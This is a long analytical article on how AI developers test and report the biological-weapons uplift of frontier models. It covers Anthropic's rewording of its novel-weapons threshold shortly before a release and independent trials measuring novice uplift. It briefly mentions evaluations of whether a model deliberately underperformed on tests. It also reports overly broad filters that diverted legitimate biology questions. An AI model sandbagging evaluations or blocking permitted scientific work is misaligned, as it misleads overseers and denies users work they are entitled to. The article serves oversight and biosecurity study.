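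The other example is OpenAI's virology test for o3, in which the model had to choose one correct answer to each question. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, which suggests no progress. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI did not ignore it. But the easier version hid an improvement in a model that OpenAI already considered close to its High threshold.

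### Google from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 4

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report. Fortune (2025) wrote that this broke commitments Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. Google called any suggestion that it had reneged "inaccurate" and said a fuller technical report would follow. It then published a six-page model card, which Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, called "meager" (Fortune, 2025). Reed and colleagues examined the version of the card that came out on June 27, three months after the model.

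Google's next finding was more alarming. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), published on August 1, reported that the model had reached an early-warning threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This threshold is lower than Google's "critical capability level", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It flags models that might reach that level before their next full assessment. Google therefore announced a possible danger before establishing that it existed, much as OpenAI and Anthropic had done that spring and summer.

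What happens after a warning depends heavily on Google's judgement. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) requires staff to assess how close the model is to the critical level and draw up a response, usually safeguards. But if they judge that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, they may change the warning threshold instead. This can be reasonable, because a warning that comes far too early is of little use. But it also means the framework explicitly allows Google to change the threshold after seeing a model's results, and outsiders could judge whether Google had done so appropriately only if it published both the old and new thresholds.

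The same version of the framework is stricter in another respect, because it adds a "tracked" level for significant risks that fall short of critical. When a model reaches either level, Google may consider rivals' existing models in deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if those models are equally capable and poorly protected. It sets no limit on how much risk a series of such releases may add.

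In July 2026, Google still said that none of its models had reached the critical level. Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said that if one did and the safeguards were inadequate, "we would not be launching", according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026).

Google published far more about its next generation of models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, spends 12 pages on weapons of this kind, twice the length of the whole Gemini 2.5 Pro card. It assesses Argon against both the critical and the tracked levels, and covers testing by outside groups and whether the model recognized tests or deliberately did badly on them. A separate part covers how well the safeguards withstand attempts to get chemical and biological help. Google might test any leading model this way, but these tests mean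 it does not have to base its case for releasing Argon only on the model's lack of ability.

Later that month Google announced an even stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon. *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026) describes an initial release limited to people who defend computer systems. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, which lists models by date, has no entry for Carbon between Argon on October 13 and the next model on November 5. Google's framework allows the company to skip a full assessment before a low-risk release to a small number of trusted testers if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Nothing published shows that Google used this exception for Carbon. A restricted release limits misuse, but this kind of exception lets a company give customers a model, and gain publicity from it, before outsiders have seen any biology results.

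### Meta and xAI

Meta has the thinnest public record of the large American developers, though it was early to run a human trial. Ho and Berg mention a written uplift trial for Llama 3, but the Future of Life Institute listed none for Meta in July 2025, after Llama 4 came out. Detailed reporting matters more for the Llama models than for most because their weights are open. Meta's reporting has since improved. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* groups the documentation for Muse Spark, a newer Meta model, with more recent reports in which companies state their thresholds and outside tests much more explicitly.

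xAI began to publish biology results two months after Ho and Berg's count. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company named the model's expert-level biology as its area of highest concern. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, gives scores on five public benchmarks alongside those of human experts.

| Test | Humans | Grok 4 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology knowledge | 61% | 87% | 91% |
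| Virology troubleshooting | 22% | 55% | 54% |
| ProtocolQA (multiple-choice) | 79% | 76% | 79% |
| Interpreting scientific figures | 77% | 29% | 66% |
| Cloning Scenarios | 60% | 45% | 67% |

xAI wrote that Grok 4.20 "performs worse than human baselines" on the last two tests. For Cloning Scenarios, its own table shows the opposite. The sentence would have been true of Grok 4, so the likeliest explanation is that someone reused an old description. The gap is only about two questions out of 33, too small to show that the model is better than the experts. But the mistake makes Grok look safer, and it concerns the one multiple-choice test that o1-preview had clearly failed in 2024. Grok 4.20 did not clearly fail it, so xAI could no longer use that test to rule out danger.

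The larger problem is that the card sets no threshold at which a score would count as dangerous. The model matches or beats experts on four of five tests, but xAI does not explain what it thinks that means. The company concludes that with its safeguards the model does not pose "significantly more risk than prior generations", which is reassuring only if the earlier models were safe. It reports no trial with human participants. It also ran the biology tests only on the single-agent version, although it sells another in which several agents work together. If several agents do better at biology than one, the published scores understate what customers can get.

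xAI deserves credit for testing the model without its safeguards and for responding to the results with filters that block requests for restricted biological and chemical knowledge. It added that the human scores probably underestimate what specialists can do in their own subjects. That is a fair caution about the benchmarks, but it does little to show that the model cannot help a novice.

### Does secrecy explain the gaps?

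Developers can say that details of their tests would help attackers, and for some details this is clearly right. A full set of questions about weapons, or a marking scheme that lists the steps of a good plan, could guide an attacker. A description of the prompts that drew out a model's best answers could also help someone misuse it, and might be useful to a competitor.

McCaslin and colleagues accept this concern and propose that the developer leave the sensitive details out of its public report and share them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute. That body then publicly states what it found. Reed and colleagues counted a criterion as met when a company had done this. McCaslin and colleagues also suggest removing the most dangerous parts of sample questions, as OpenAI did in its GPT-4 study.

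Publishing many of the omitted details would carry no such danger. Outside researchers had already published the expert scores missing from Google's report. The number of questions in a test or the size of a confidence interval would not help anyone build a weapon. Ho and Berg also thought secrecy was unlikely to be "the full story", since companies left out harmless facts such as who had done the red-teaming. Amazon describes its scenarios in some detail but gives no effect sizes, whereas a policy of secrecy would lead it to withhold the scenarios and publish the effect sizes.

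Haste, a lack of interest and fear of criticism are plausible alternative explanations. Companies that publish more expose themselves to more criticism, as Anthropic found with its fivefold cut-off. The evidence for haste is strongest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google launched before its safety report was ready, although that shows pressure on the reporting and not on the results. McCaslin and colleagues note that developers usually write these reports on "aggressive commercial schedules". Under their standard, each company would state how long its staff had to interpret the results before release. Disclosing that figure would not help an attacker, and it would give outsiders direct evidence of the time pressure on testers.

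## Claude Mythos 5 and the novel-weapons threshold

Anthropic publishes each version of its policy, so outsiders can check whether a model would have passed under an earlier rule. This mattered in June 2026, when the company released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The two are the same model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners, while anyone could use Fable 5.

In the system card, Anthropic wrote that without safeguards Claude Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still placed the model below its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, a threshold it had rewritten two weeks earlier. It called this placement "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

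### CB-1 and CB-2

CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, is almost the same rule that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4 in 2025, except that CB-1 doesn't cover radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background make or obtain, and then use, a chemical or biological weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

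Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model reaches CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top international programs. The model is over the threshold if the team could use it to design and deploy a novel weapon from start to finish, but would have had to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists if it had only the AI models of 2023.

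### From "significantly help" to "functionally substitute"

In March 2025, Anthropic first added a higher weapons threshold, which concerned help for state programs. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026, with a broader rule. Anthropic quoted this rule in its *Risk Report* (2026) that month. Version 3.3 replaced that rule on May 26. Anthropic lists no further change to CB-2 in version 3.4, so the details in the right-hand column should date from May.

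| | February 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Help the model gives | "Significantly help" | "Functionally substitute" for scarce expertise |
| Typical user | Moderately resourced team with expert backing | Team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| Potential damage | "Far beyond" COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Baseline | Not stated | AI models of 2023 |

Under the new wording, a weapon no longer has to be far worse than COVID-19, which makes the threshold easier to meet. But the model must now replace an expert instead of just helping one. This stricter condition matters more in practice, because developers can test how much a model helps but not how many people a hypothetical weapon would kill.

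Suppose a well-funded team has a 5% chance of developing a new weapon on its own, 15% with an AI model and 40% with a world-leading specialist. (The numbers are invented.) The model triples the team's chances, which most people would call significant help, but it is a poor substitute for the specialist. It would meet the February standard for help but not the May one.

Anthropic explained the change in one line of the policy's changelog, saying it had revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of the change, reports that Anthropic described it in another system card as a clarification, not a substantive revision. That description is hard to accept, since a model could meet one version of the threshold but not the other. Anthropic called its smaller April edits to the policy "mostly clarificatory",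 but did not use that word in the changelog for May.

### The evidence on Mythos 5

Anthropic's judgement had been easier in February. It had asked PhD-level experts to plan a difficult virology project with Claude's help, and had decided that an average of 1.8 or more critical failures would rule out danger. The average was 5.6. Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, did beat human specialists on several automated tests, but Anthropic considered at least one of those tests a weak signal. It concluded that Opus 4.6 could not significantly help anyone make weapons worse than COVID-19.

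In June, Anthropic gave no comparable figure for Mythos 5, and the strongest evidence supported the opposite conclusion. It came from a defensive exercise in which six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, planned how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Each biologist worked with an expert in using language models, and all six teams used Mythos 5.

Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The teams finished their plans in 16 hours, and graders estimated that the same work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Anthropic wrote that access to the model seemed to have "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge".

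With only six teams, generalists would take the top two places about 20% of the time even if specialist and generalist teams were equally good, so the result does not show that generalists were better. It is stronger evidence that the specialists had no large advantage. If a specialist team normally had a 70% chance of beating a generalist one, a result like this would happen only about 5% of the time (assuming scores follow a bell curve). But every team used AI, so nobody measured how far apart the two groups would have been without the model. The figure of 72.5 days is an estimate, and nobody carried out the plans that the teams spent their 16 hours on.

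Anthropic also ran automated tests. The table includes the results for Mythos 5.1, the updated model that it released on September 1.

| Test | Result Anthropic considers notable | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Above 80% | 77% | 81% |
| Long virology task 2 | Above 80% | 91% | 87% |
| Virology questions (updated version) | At least 22.1%, the expert average | 59% | 58% |
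| Designing biological sequences | Above the 75th percentile of 57 specialists | Above | Above |
| Predicting how sequences behave | Above the 75th percentile of 57 specialists | Above the 90th | Above the 90th |

The virology tests concern known weapons. In 2025, a score above 80% on a long virology task counted as a sign that a model was dangerous, but Anthropic now calls such a score "notable". Anthropic said Mythos 5 scored lower on one of the tests because it writes shorter answers and skips small steps that the marking scheme rewards.

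The two sequence tests are more relevant to novel weapons. Anthropic calls them necessary but insufficient indicators of danger. Mythos 5 did well on both, so Anthropic could not use them to rule out CB-2. In another test, the model had to predict which altered versions of a harmless biological component would still work. Several older models did worse when given potentially misleading training data, but Mythos 5 did not. Anthropic took this as a sign of better scientific judgement.

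Experts who put questions to the model called it the strongest they had evaluated. Several said it had done work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant.

Anthropic placed the model below CB-2 mainly because it rarely came up with ideas that reviewers considered new and because it had poor strategic judgement. It would notice a flaw in a plan but carry on, and it missed how errors add up over a long project. In a trial with five teams of three, nobody produced a plan without critical gaps.

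These are real obstacles to developing a new weapon. But Anthropic also gave less weight to the test results because getting the best out of a model takes scientific skill, experience with language models and often several attempts. That would be a good argument about novices, but it is weaker for CB-2 because the team in Anthropic's definition has millions of dollars and could hire people with those skills.

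The new wording also leaves unclear how broad a model's expertise must be. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 does not substitute for "most forms of world-class human expertise", but that it might now replace world-class experts in a few areas. A team that lacked only a specialist in one of those areas might then be able to finish its work with the model. Anthropic evidently reads CB-2 as requiring a broader ability than that, but its definition refers to recruiting "one of a small number" of specialists.

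### Would Mythos 5 have met the old wording?

It probably would have. Anthropic wrote in June that the model could likely speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". That is hard to distinguish from significant help. The company came close to acknowledging this in its August risk report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic wrote that its models may provide significant uplift to the relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold.

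The scale Anthropic's experts use to rate a model shows how much the two wordings differ. It runs from 0, for help no better than a textbook or a simple web search, to 4, for insights that few people in the world could provide. A 2 means the model "saves expert meaningful time", and a 3 means using it is like consulting a knowledgeable specialist. A 2 or a 3 could plausibly count as significant help, but only a 4 resembles a replacement for a world-leading expert. Anthropic reported in September that the biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median rating of 2, and that no expert had yet given any model a 4.

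The February wording required a weapon capable of far more harm than COVID-19. Anthropic did not say in June whether Mythos 5 could help with anything that destructive, so it is unclear whether the model met that requirement. A strict reader could also argue that significant help has to cover the whole process, including steps where the model's plans had critical gaps. Anthropic could have resolved these doubts by judging Mythos 5 under both wordings, but it reported a conclusion only under the new one.

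### Safeguards without a finding

Anthropic strengthened the safeguards even though it had decided that the model was below CB-2. It already treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, so Fable 5 had filters to prevent it from helping with known weapons. Anthropic then added filters that restrict advanced biology research in general. When they detect such a request in Anthropic's apps, an older Claude Opus model answers instead. Scientists with a legitimate need can apply for access to the model's full abilities.

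Anthropic had written in its February risk report that blocking every use relevant to novel weapons could slow beneficial research, and that it was not clear any such measure would pass a cost-benefit test for society. Applying wider filters in June was therefore a change of policy. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, observed that the filters send users to the older model for a "(sometimes comically) broad range of biological questions".

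Release pressure seems to have contributed to that breadth. Anthropic wrote that it had prioritized the filters' robustness and coverage over their precision "in order to launch Fable more quickly". In this case, the hurry made the safeguards stricter, and they flagged more of legitimate biologists' work as a result.

The safeguards are weaker against theft. Anthropic acknowledged that a sophisticated, well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of gaining access to the model's biological abilities without safeguards. Anthropic did not think such states were making this a priority, or that its model was easier to access than others on the market. It judged the overall risk from novel weapons to be low but higher than for any previous model.

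### A correction or a raised bar?

There were good reasons to rewrite the threshold. Nobody had said how much help to expert teams was "significant", and even a search engine or a good textbook gives them some. Any model useful to professional biologists would eventually meet that standard, whether or not it removed an important obstacle. The new wording identifies the obstacle as a shortage of specialists. Anthropic had also admitted in February, before Mythos 5, that it had not yet worked out which kinds of help would matter most.

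The timing is the main reason for suspicion. Anthropic changed the rule 14 days before releasing a model that probably met the old version, and by then it had very likely begun testing that model. It had made a similar change before, narrowing its ASL-3 security standard eight days before launching Claude Opus 4. The timing could be innocent, because a company may only notice that a rule is vague when a model gets close to it, but a developer can explain almost any late change that way.

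A CB-2 finding would not have stopped the launch, so it is unclear what Anthropic would have gained by deliberately raising the bar. Under the July version of its policy, Anthropic plans to respond to a CB-2 model by extending protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, which it did anyway, and by advising policymakers on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats.

A finding that Mythos 5 had crossed the CB-2 threshold would have been awkward for Anthropic because of its own security advice. Anthropic recommends that any developer with a CB-2 model make a strong argument that attackers could not do catastrophic harm with a stolen copy. It thinks this would probably require a demanding level of protection on a scale devised by RAND. Anthropic does not promise to follow this recommendation on its own, but it could hardly have claimed to be following it when it had just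 conceded a significant chance of theft by a determined state. The new wording spared Anthropic from publicly falling short of its own advice, though no published evidence shows that this was the motive.

The burden of proof also differs between the two thresholds. Anthropic assumes that a strong new model has reached CB-1 unless there is compelling evidence that it hasn't. For CB-2, it weighed the evidence and decided the model fell short, although it described Mythos 5 as "near the border". The policy it used for Claude Opus 4 required staff to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless they could show it was far enough below. Applying that rule to CB-2 would have changed the verdict on Mythos 5, whichever wording Anthropic used.

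### Mythos 5.1

Anthropic sounded more certain about Mythos 5.1, even though it found modest improvements over Mythos 5. It wrote in September that it had "determined" that the model does not cross CB-2. It mentioned some uncertainty but no longer called the judgement much less clear than before.

Part of the explanation is that the experts were less impressed by the new model. Biologists who had tried both models rated it equal or worse. Two of the three chemists rated it level with Mythos 5, at about the standard of a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0. One person's rating can easily change the overall result in a panel this small, and such a wide range suggests that the ratings depend heavily on who questions the model and what they ask.

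Anthropic repeated the crop exercise with two specialist teams and three generalist ones. This time the specialists did slightly better, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic and the company that ran the exercise agreed that generalists "largely overcome the expertise gap" in this scenario. With five or six teams in each exercise, chance could easily explain the reversal since June, so it does not show that the new model helps generalists less. On the narrow question of whether the model can replace specialists, both exercises point towards CB-2.

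Anthropic relied on the two weaknesses it had found in Mythos 5 and added two more. The new model almost never invented citations, but it sometimes misreported the findings of real papers, a mistake that only someone who knows the subject would catch. It also presented guesses as firm estimates and proposed experiments that ignored limits on space and staff.

However, the experts tested an earlier, helpful-only version of the model, not the one Anthropic released. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were worse in the earlier version, and said this "modestly" reduced its confidence. If those weaknesses keep the model below the threshold, testing a version that exaggerates them makes the released model look safer than it is. Anthropic said it could easily see similar weaknesses in the released model, and it kept the wider safeguards.

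### Who checked the verdict?

Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence in September 2026 agreed that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have crossed CB-2, but they were much less happy with how Anthropic had reached that conclusion. They thought it depended too heavily on the opinions of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten. They also worried that such slow, subjective tests would become impractical as models improve, and noted that Anthropic seemed to have introduced no new automated test for CB-2 since late May.

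The reviewers suspected that one existing test, on sequence design, did not bring out the model's full ability. People had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of computing and a million tokens (the small chunks of text that models process). The reviewers put the price of a million tokens at $50 and a specialist's pay at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that people received two to ten times as many resources as the model.

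Price is a rough way to compare a person with a model, but one of Anthropic's results supports the suspicion. In a second round, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 two million tokens, 24 hours and graded reports from earlier attempts, and the model improved on every measure. The graded reports may explain the gain better than the extra time does. Either way, the scores from the standard round are not an upper limit on what the model can do. A higher score would probably not have changed the verdict, because Anthropic does not treat this test as proof of danger.

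The reviewers' most serious complaint was that no independent group had checked the conclusion. Outside companies helped design, run or grade some of the biology tests, but Anthropic did not publish an outside assessment of its conclusion about chemical and biological risks. Anthropic did have METR examine the risk that the model could automate AI research. The reviewers wanted an assessor to see all the unpublished evidence, ask follow-up questions and publish a view. They pointed to SecureBio's report on a recent Anthropic risk report as an example of how this could work.

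Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviews of its risk reports, though not of every system card. The reviewer sees the unredacted text and says publicly whether the reasoning is sound and the redactions are justified. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can require a review, but The Next Web reported in August that the Trust had not asked for one.

### Known weapons and actual users

The February risk report also covered known weapons. Anthropic thought its stronger models might well have reached the threshold for these, but it judged the risk "very low but not negligible" because of its safeguards. It added that this judgment would hold even if every developer had similar models and practices, which is a stricter test than asking only how much risk its own models add.

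In August, Anthropic revised that verdict from very low to low after discovering that its biological safeguards had not covered part of its operations. Its review found no clearly concerning misuse, but the company said the discovery made it more likely that similar problems remained unknown.

On September 10, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". This matters to the dispute over CB-2 because tests with novices reveal little about what scientists could do with a model, and safeguards designed to stop novices might miss scientists' requests.

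The word "could" matters, though, because much of this work also has medical uses. The blocked requests show that some scientists ask for help in dangerous areas, but not that anyone intended to make a weapon or that Claude could have replaced an expert the user lacked.

### Warning levels between the thresholds

Mythos 5 fell between the CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds, where Anthropic's policy did not require the wider safeguards. The company added them voluntarily and could presumably remove them. A proposal published after the launch would keep both thresholds unchanged and add intermediate warning levels, each with safeguards that the developer commits to in advance.

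The argument for this is that developers can test only parts of the process of making a new weapon. They would need strong results on nearly every part to conclude that a model has crossed CB-2, but only one weak or uncertain result to conclude that it hasn't. This makes the reassuring verdict more likely even if everyone involved is honest. Anthropic's reasoning about Mythos 5 fits this description well.

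An intermediate level would depend on something a developer can measure, such as how much time a model saves on one step or how often an expert has to correct it. For example, a developer might promise to restrict advanced biology once generalists using its model match specialists on a harmless task. Mythos 5 would have triggered that rule in June, and Anthropic would have had to explain any decision not to act on it.

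Anthropic moved away from such rules in 2024, when it dropped the requirement to use tests specified in advance. It did so because those tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and because its best tests changed too often. Small trials would also make such rules unreliable. The generalists won in June and narrowly lost in September, so a rule that required them to win would have triggered the safeguards for Mythos 5 but not for its more capable successor.

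Developers could reduce that problem by running larger trials and by keeping safeguards in place until strong evidence shows they are unnecessary. It would be harder to stop them from rewriting an intermediate level when a model approaches it. Google already has early-warning thresholds, but its framework lets staff change them after a model reaches one. A developer could at least promise to judge any model already in testing under both the old and new wording. If Anthropic had done this in June, readers would know whether Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold in force two weeks before its release.

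## What independent trials found

The labs' ratings depend on how much a model helps real people, but most of their own tests measured this indirectly or with few participants. Since late 2025, outside researchers have published larger studies of the same question. The developers' industry body helped pay for the largest laboratory trial, so these studies are not wholly independent of the developers.

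### Eight weeks in a laboratory

That trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks with low-risk materials. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the tasks together model the laboratory work of producing a virus. Three tasks formed a core sequence, and the main outcome was whether a participant completed all three.

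An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4 and o3. The models ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. Participants knew the goal of each task but had to work out the method and choose their own materials. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

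The Frontier Model Forum, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded the study. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorized publication, but Hong and colleagues write that the funders had no authority over the design. They thank staff at several AI companies for help with design and operations. They don't say who supplied the models without filters, though supplying them presumably required the developers' cooperation.

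The team registered the main outcome before the trial began and its statistical plan before it knew who was in which group, which limited any influence on the result. It lowered the pass mark for one core task after the trial had ended, but it still didn't know the groups, so it could not have chosen a mark to favour one result. Anthropic probably had no similar safeguard when it reworded its novel-weapons threshold shortly before it released Claude Mythos 5.

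| Share of participants who succeeded | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (the main outcome) | 7% | 5% |
| Core task 1 | 55% | 69% |
| Core task 2 | 18% | 16% |
| Core task 3 | 12% | 18% |
| Warm-up task | 78% | 82% |
| Extra task | 7% | 10% |

Only nine people completed the core sequence, five with the internet alone and four with the models. The success rate with the models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut novices' chances of success by about three-quarters or multiplied them by more than two and a half.

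### "No uplift" and "some uplift"

People who read the trial as showing no uplift rely on the main outcome. The team chose this measure in advance, and it is the closest match to the danger, since making a virus requires completing every stage. The result also contradicted forecasters, who had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models would finish the core sequence.

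The case for some uplift comes from everything below the main outcome. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks. On the first core task the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), and it was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. Those with models also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into 22 smaller steps, more people with models got through 21 of them. (Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, gives 16 of 17.)

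Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian analysis, a method that assigns a probability to each possible size of effect. They estimated that the models made novices 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% probability that the true figure lay between 0.74 and 2.62. The probability that the models helped at all was about 86%. For the core sequence alone, the estimate was 1.32, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35.

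Both readings have weaknesses. The team decided on the Bayesian analysis after seeing how few people had finished. Leading on 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same people produced all the results and nobody could reach a late step without completing the earlier ones. A few able participants could therefore put their group ahead on almost every step. Marcus's coin-toss argument about OpenAI's GPT-4 study had the same flaw.

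The main outcome is even more fragile, because two more successes in the group with models would have put that group ahead. To reach statistical significance against the internet group's five successes, it would have needed 13 (by a one-sided Fisher's exact test), or about 2.6 times the success rate. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

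The trial is much better evidence against a large effect. The 95% interval for the core sequence runs from a loss of about 10 percentage points to a gain of about 7. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial who had criticized OpenAI's rating of o1-preview, wrote for METR (2026) that a future trial might find a larger uplift, such as 15 points. The 2025 results exclude a gain of that size. The models probably helped the average novice a little, but the trial does not prove it.

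### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on computer-based tasks with models of the same generation. The study tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems and reported that people with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87). Participants could choose among models from several developers on a platform that tracked their use. Most of the researchers worked at SecureBio or Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing services to AI developers. The main text names no outside funder.

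The figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the improvement in accuracy. Accuracy rose roughly 3.4 times, from about 5% to 17%. That is still a big gain, and the lower end of the interval is well above 1.

Novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores existed. They got 28% on SecureBio's virology questions, compared with 22% for the experts and 5% for novices without AI. But the novices had up to 90 minutes for each question and the experts had 15 to 30, so the extra time may explain some of the novices' advantage. Only ten novices, none with a scientific background, took these tests, though each answered many questions.

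The models gave no advantage on a long virology task, where the group with them scored 53% and the group without them 58%. Everyone in that part of the study received the key scientific paper, which Zhang and colleagues think removed most of the need to search the literature. On other tasks, then, models may help partly by finding the right source. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so this result alone is weak evidence.

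Zhang and colleagues draw a strong conclusion about safeguards from the finding that about 90% of participants with access to models gave no indication of difficulty getting past them. This is weaker evidence than a direct test of the safeguards would be, because participants may have had difficulty without mentioning it, and many of their questions may not have triggered a refusal.

### Two government laboratories

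The US-funded Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a much smaller physical test with ten of its own employees. Five used OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and five used the internet alone. Three people with o1 completed the three-day task on the first attempt, compared with one without it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* calls this consistent with uplift, which is fair, but if o1 made no difference, a lead at least that large would still occur by chance about 26% of the time.

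After a second attempt, the total with o1 rose to four. The paper gives the total without o1 as three, but its description of the attempts adds up to two. Experts helped anyone in either group who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap.

The Los Alamos researchers recommend tasks that almost nobody can finish without AI, because a task that is too easy leaves the model no room to help. The core sequence in the larger trial was too hard, and hardly anyone finished it with or without AI. A good task has to be difficult without AI but possible with it, and researchers can't know whether a task meets both conditions until they have run the trial.

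In the pilot's early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could talk and process video repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Using o1 fixed this, but volunteers complained that its long answers slowed them down.

The UK AI Security Institute has reported more worrying results from its own laboratory work. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes a study in which non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable procedure for a virology task as those using only the internet. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that procedures written by models have proved feasible in a real laboratory. Writing a workable procedure is harder than answering a quiz, but it is not the same as carrying one out. Transformer also mentions internal studies in which novices using AI succeeded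 at hard laboratory tasks. Their success alone doesn't show that AI helped, because some novices in Active Site's internet group succeeded too.

### Why the written and physical results differ

Some of the gap between the two main studies comes from their use of different units. Their success ratios were about 3.4 on written problems and 1.4 on laboratory tasks. The age of the models explains little of the remaining gap, because participants in both studies used o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude models from the first half of 2025.

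The obvious explanation is hands-on skill, which a written study doesn't test. If that skill is the main obstacle, a written study's result overstates what a novice could do in practice. Participants in both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to hold and move things. Over the eight weeks, participants with access to the models came to see them as less helpful, while those without access became more convinced that AI would have been useful.

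But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, later found that many of the failures began before the lab work did. They examined the laboratory notebooks and chat transcripts for the second core task, the only one on which the group with models did worse. Participants first had to choose materials and a method, which they could do entirely at a computer. The original paper counted 56 of the 77 people with models as having requested the right materials. But many of them had requested several options, and the notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones.

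| Second core task, group with AI models | People |
|---|---|
| Started in the trial | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

If 56 people had reached the laboratory stage with the right plan, the success rate there would be only 21%, which would suggest that practical skill was a severe obstacle. Starting from 29 people, the rate is 41%. That may be too high for novices in general, since the people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory, and Rodriguez and colleagues describe it as an upper figure. Still, the models often gave wrong advice on a problem that required no manual skill, and a better model could correct that even if users were no more skilled.

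Time limits could bias the estimates in either direction. In the written study, novices had more time than experts, which made the novices look better by comparison. In the laboratory study, everyone had eight weeks, while a real attacker could take a year. With more time, the uplift would shrink if the models mainly save time, as the six-day lead on one task suggests, because people without them would eventually catch up. It would grow if the models solve problems that novices could never solve alone.

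Both studies probably understate what a skilled user could get from the same models. On two of the written tests, the best model working alone scored 49% and 61%, compared with 25% and 42% for novices using models. In the laboratory, 40% of the people with models never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model find the fault. However, the people who used the models most were not significantly more likely to succeed at the first core task, so practice might help less than expected. If the question is what an ordinary novice would manage, the results should reflect poor use of the model.

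Active Site also provided an equipped laboratory and separated the stages, which made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. This raises the success rate of both groups, but its effect on uplift is uncertain. But small gains at each stage can multiply over a longer project. If a model made a person 1.2 times as likely (an invented figure) to get through each of five independent stages, they would be about 2.5 times as likely to finish.

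### How the labs' judgements compare

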